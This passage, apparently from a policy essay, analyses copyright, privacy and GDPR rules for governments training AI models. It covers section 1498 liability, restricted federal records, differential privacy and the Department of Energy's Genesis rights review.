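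The same rule protects companies that copy on the government's behalf, as long as they have its authorisation or consent. A federal procurement rule, *27.201-1 General*, confirms that copyright owners cannot sue such a contractor directly. The standard consent clause it mentions applies to patents, so a company building a model for the government would want explicit consent to copy text and would need to stay within it. *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors*, from the law firm Wiley, describes a patent case in which the protection depended on whether the contract required the invention. By analogy, a contractor that chose on its own to download a pirate library could probably be sued like any other company.

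At the usual minimum of $750 per work, a library of 480,000 works, about the number in Anthropic's settlement, would cost the government $360 million. That is less than 0.2 per cent of the $244 billion a year that Berg and Ho assume for a project as large as Apollo, so copyright would be a minor expense for such a project. The table compares the government's position with that of other American builders, supposing that each copied these works and could not rely on fair use:

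| Builder | What owners could recover | Can a court stop the copying? |
|---|---|---|
| Company | $360 million to $72 billion in statutory damages | Yes |
| Private university | The same, or only provable losses and profits if it reasonably thought its copying was fair | Yes |
| State university | Usually nothing | Yes |
| Federal government, including authorised contractors | Reasonable compensation of at least $360 million | No |

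These amounts assume that every owner registered in time and makes a claim. Many might not bother to sue the government for $750, especially since, as Patry notes, they cannot recover their lawyers' fees.

Compensation could also exceed the minimum. In *Bitmanagement Software v. United States*, a German company sued for many millions of dollars because the US Navy had copied its graphics program onto hundreds of thousands of computers. The Court of Federal Claims considered what price the two sides would have agreed on for the Navy's actual use, and in 2022 awarded $154,400. A judge who treated training data the same way might look at licences that AI companies have bought. A price like the one Microsoft reportedly paid for HarperCollins books would put the bill far above the minimum.

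Section 1498 does not apply to claims that arise in a foreign country. If the US government published a model and people in Germany downloaded it, a German court could decide under German law whether the weights contained protected works. The section also covers only copying done for the government. If officials merged the AI companies for a few years and then let them return to selling products, as Aschenbrenner imagines, the companies might need licences for any memorised text in the models they took with them.

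A government that can use copyrighted work without permission has little reason to bargain with authors, who could not hold out for a better price. But copyright owners would be entitled to some payment without having to prove a lost sale, and the public might get a model that no single company controlled. Whether this is fair depends largely on who gets to use the model.

### Text that belongs to the public

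Work that American federal employees write as part of their jobs, including many agency reports, official statistics and speeches, has no copyright in the United States. Court opinions are also free to copy. But most researchers at the national laboratories work for contractors, including universities, which run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 laboratories. A laboratory report can therefore be under copyright even though taxpayers funded it. The government usually has a licence to use such reports, but another builder might not.

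Public-domain books are another source. In 2025 Harvard's library released the text of nearly a million volumes, about 242 billion tokens. A university could use all of it without copyright permission, but it would have made up only 1.6 per cent of Apertus's training data.

### Records the government already holds

Governments also have enormous collections of records that nobody else can copy. Some people imagine that this gives a state project a large advantage in data, but the most detailed American records have strict limits:

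| Records | Main restriction |
|---|---|
| Tax returns | Officials can share them only as the tax code allows, and unauthorised disclosure is a crime |
| Census answers | Sworn staff can use them only for statistics, and individual answers stay closed for 72 years |
| Medicare and veterans' health records | Research generally requires the patient's permission, an approved waiver or the removal of identifying details |
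| Classified documents | Readers need a security clearance and a reason to see them |

Under the Privacy Act of 1974, a federal agency usually needs a person's written consent to disclose a record about them from a filing system it searches by name or number. The exceptions include disclosures for uses compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. The act may not apply to a collection of web pages that nobody searches by name, but it clearly applies to files on taxpayers or veterans. No equivalent federal privacy law covers all the personal data that American companies hold.

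These limits matter especially because models can memorise their training data. If a model can repeat part of a tax return, releasing its weights could amount to disclosing that return. A model trained on secret documents would probably have to remain secret for the same reason. Gil told Congress that some Genesis models will be classified. They could be useful inside the government without being available to anyone else.

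A technique called differential privacy offers a partial solution. During training, engineers limit the influence of each piece of data and add random noise, so that the finished model would be almost as likely to come out the same way without that piece. More precisely, for any two datasets A and B that differ in one piece, and any set S of possible models:

P(training on A gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on B gives a model in S) + δ

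Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy. Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters that it released in 2025, with ε at most 2 and δ close to zero. The guarantee applied to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, so it would not protect a fact that appeared in many sequences. Google judged the model to be about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. This gap might be acceptable for a tool that analyses health records, but it would be a serious drawback for a model meant to reach the frontier.

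### Personal data and European public authorities

Web text is full of personal information, such as names, opinions and accounts of illness. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone who uses such information needs a legal basis. AI companies mostly rely on "legitimate interests", which means they must show that they have a lawful aim, that they need the data to achieve it, and that the rights of the people the data describes do not outweigh that aim. In May 2025 a court in Cologne accepted this argument from Meta and refused to stop it from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts.

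Article 6(1) of the GDPR bars public authorities from relying on legitimate interests to process personal data for their official tasks. According to the regulation's preamble, this is because lawmakers should decide when authorities may process such data. An authority therefore usually has to show that it needs the data for a public-interest task assigned to it by national or EU law. Consent is rarely an alternative, since people may not feel free to refuse the state, and nobody could ask everyone who appears on the web.

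A ministry that wanted to train a model on web pages might have to wait for parliament to pass a law, while a company could start after making its own assessment. During that wait, elected representatives could debate the project and set limits, such as which kinds of data the ministry may use and how long it may keep them. Even with a law in place, the ministry would need a further justification to use sensitive information, such as data about health, religion or political opinions, as companies do.

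Many public universities in Europe also count as public authorities. They can often use personal data on the legal basis that research is their public task. The GDPR relaxes some rules for researchers, who can, for example, reuse data collected for another purpose and need not contact every person in a dataset if this would take disproportionate effort. In return, they must protect the data, preferably by removing identifying details where the research allows.

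That is hard to do with trillions of words. The Apertus team used software to find email addresses, internet addresses and bank account numbers and replace them with neutral markers. The team skipped this step for code and mathematics because the software often mistook ordinary strings for personal data. Pattern searches also can't recognise a blog post that describes a named neighbour's illness.

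### How Genesis reviews rights

The American government has the legal power to copy works without permission, but it is asking permission to use at least some of the data in Genesis-Science-1. The Department of Energy has invited universities, companies and laboratories to contribute scientific text, code and data. Each applicant proposes terms of use and specifies how others may handle the material. The application form collects only descriptions, so applicants hand over no data before the review. The review has five stages: scientific fit, rights and handling, the availability of experts, technical integration and final selection. The department also wants any open-weight models that others contribute to have "transparent provenance", meaning that it can tell where they came from.

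This is probably the sensible approach for a model whose weights anyone in the world will be able to download, because section 1498 gives no protection abroad. The department also needs the contributors' help to test the model, and they would be less willing to help if officials had taken their data without asking.

The review covers contributed material, but Arcee is responsible for preparing the full training data set. If the data included copyrighted web pages and a court found that copying them was not fair use, Arcee's liability would depend on whether it had copied them for the government and with the government's consent. Arcee also sells AI models to businesses, so a judge might have to decide which copies it made for the government and which for itself.
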